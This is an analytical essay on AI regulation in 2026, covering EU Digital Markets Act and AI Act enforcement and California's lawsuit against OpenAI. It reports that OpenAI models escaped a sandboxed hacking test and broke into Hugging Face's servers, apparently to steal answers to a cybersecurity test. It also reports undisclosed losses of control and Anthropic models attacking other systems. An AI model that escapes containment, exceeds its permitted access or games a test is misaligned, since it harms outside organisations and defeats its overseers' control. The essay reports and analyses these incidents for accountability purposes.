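The Commission responds to this kind of compliance by making the duties more exact. In July 2026 it specified which Android features Google must open to rival AI assistants and which search data it must share, and fined Google €890 million in two other DMA cases. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google has appealed against both specifications. A precise duty makes it harder for a company to comply only on paper, but also gives it something specific to challenge in court. The regulator must also understand the technology well enough to write the specification. For phones, officials can learn much of this from rivals who want access. In AI safety,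 no companies except perhaps competing developers have both the knowledge and a commercial interest in a stricter rule.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. The models broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach its servers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

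OpenAI acknowledged that the models had bypassed its controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face concluded that the attack was an attempt to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models or data (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

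### The AI Office's first demands

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's approach to providers had been "very cooperative" until its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Later that month the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal demands for information.

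Mätzler dates the Commission's use of its powers to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had already used them that week. Monday 24 August fits that report, and Mätzler's firm was in a good position to know.

The AI Office sent one set of demands, about safety, to developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. It left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. Leaving them out is roughly what Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend, though it could also reward developers that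 are merely good at talking to officials.

The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq describes them as providers that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. (Euractiv's account is slightly broader and suggests that failing to do either could bring a demand.)

The demands can lead to much stronger measures:

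1. If a company does not answer, the Commission can repeat the request, and the company then risks a fine. It can also fine a company for false or misleading answers.
2. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.
3. The Commission can require the company to correct the problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.
4. It can fine the company for breaking the Act itself.

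An evaluation by the AI Office would matter most to a developer that has chosen tests that make its models look good, because the developer would no longer control the measurements.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, and that Chinese companies were among those it had asked. If many of the companies that replied had stayed out of the informal talks, the formal demand got them to respond after an invitation had failed to bring them in. But the Commission hasn't published the replies or named the companies, so outsiders can't tell how complete the answers were or whether anyone refused.

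A few days later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that both companies had admitted that their software attacked other companies during tests.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports further details that Virkkunen gave in November. The developers had replied to the first requests, and the AI Office was analysing their answers. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and how many were in Europe. Both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

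Virkkunen suggested that companies sometimes don't know what their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, are doing. If she is right, some gaps in incident reports reflect a lack of capacity rather than concealment, even at the world's most capable developers. A developer can't report an escape it hasn't noticed, so a larger fine would help only by making it pay for better monitoring.

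The Act's reach is also uncertain. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to such incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Virkkunen maintains that the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle. A developer could challenge this in court, as Apple did with the DMA. By early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly announced an evaluation or a fine under these rules.

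### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office was monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law.

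On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which in California law means that it harms a community or a considerable number of people.

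Neither of the two claims is brought under SB 53. The state could still use it, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, including violations of other statutes, but news accounts of the complaint don't mention SB 53. Bonta had good reasons to rely on older laws. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute showed how hard it is to prove that a developer broke its own framework. The older laws also let Bonta ask the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

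The civil penalties sought are small by comparison, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 alleged incidents once, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, or about three minutes of revenue at $70 billion a year. The total could be much higher, because California courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a state appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties counted this way against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Even so, a court order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more.

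Much of the case consists of allegations that OpenAI has not accepted and no court has tested.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models escaped a test and compromised Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI acknowledges this |
| The models accessed five customer datasets | Finding of Hugging Face's own investigation |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing but disclosed only 27 cases | Alleged; the state says the total comes from OpenAI |
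| OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites | Alleged |
| OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices | Alleged |
| OpenAI has not answered the state's detailed questions | Alleged; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |

The 80 incidents are ones that OpenAI itself reported to the state, not confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK points out. Some may have been trivial, and a developer that looks harder will find more. The gap between 80 and 27 matters more for judging OpenAI's openness. It could mean that OpenAI hid embarrassing incidents from the public, or that it published only those that affected outsiders or seemed important.

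Bonta's office said the attacks might be the "tip of the iceberg" and that their full scope was unknown because OpenAI had not answered its questions (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). If so, OpenAI may have resisted by withholding information, or it may have cooperated on most matters and left some questions unanswered, perhaps because its lawyers expected a lawsuit or because it didn't know the answers.

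OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It also said that it had worked extensively and transparently on the problem since July and would continue to engage constructively with the attorney general. The claim that other laboratories share the problem has some support, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems. That would not be a defence if OpenAI had misled the public about its own safeguards. But if developers that disclose more incidents attract more lawsuits, others may disclose less.

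Other states have not yet sued over the attack. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and a coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over a different matter, the harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to its users. Florida filed the first of those suits in June (SiliconANGLE, *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

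The court had not ruled on the merits of California's case by early December 2026. The first informative ruling may come well before a trial, when the court decides how much of OpenAI's internal testing record the company must hand over.
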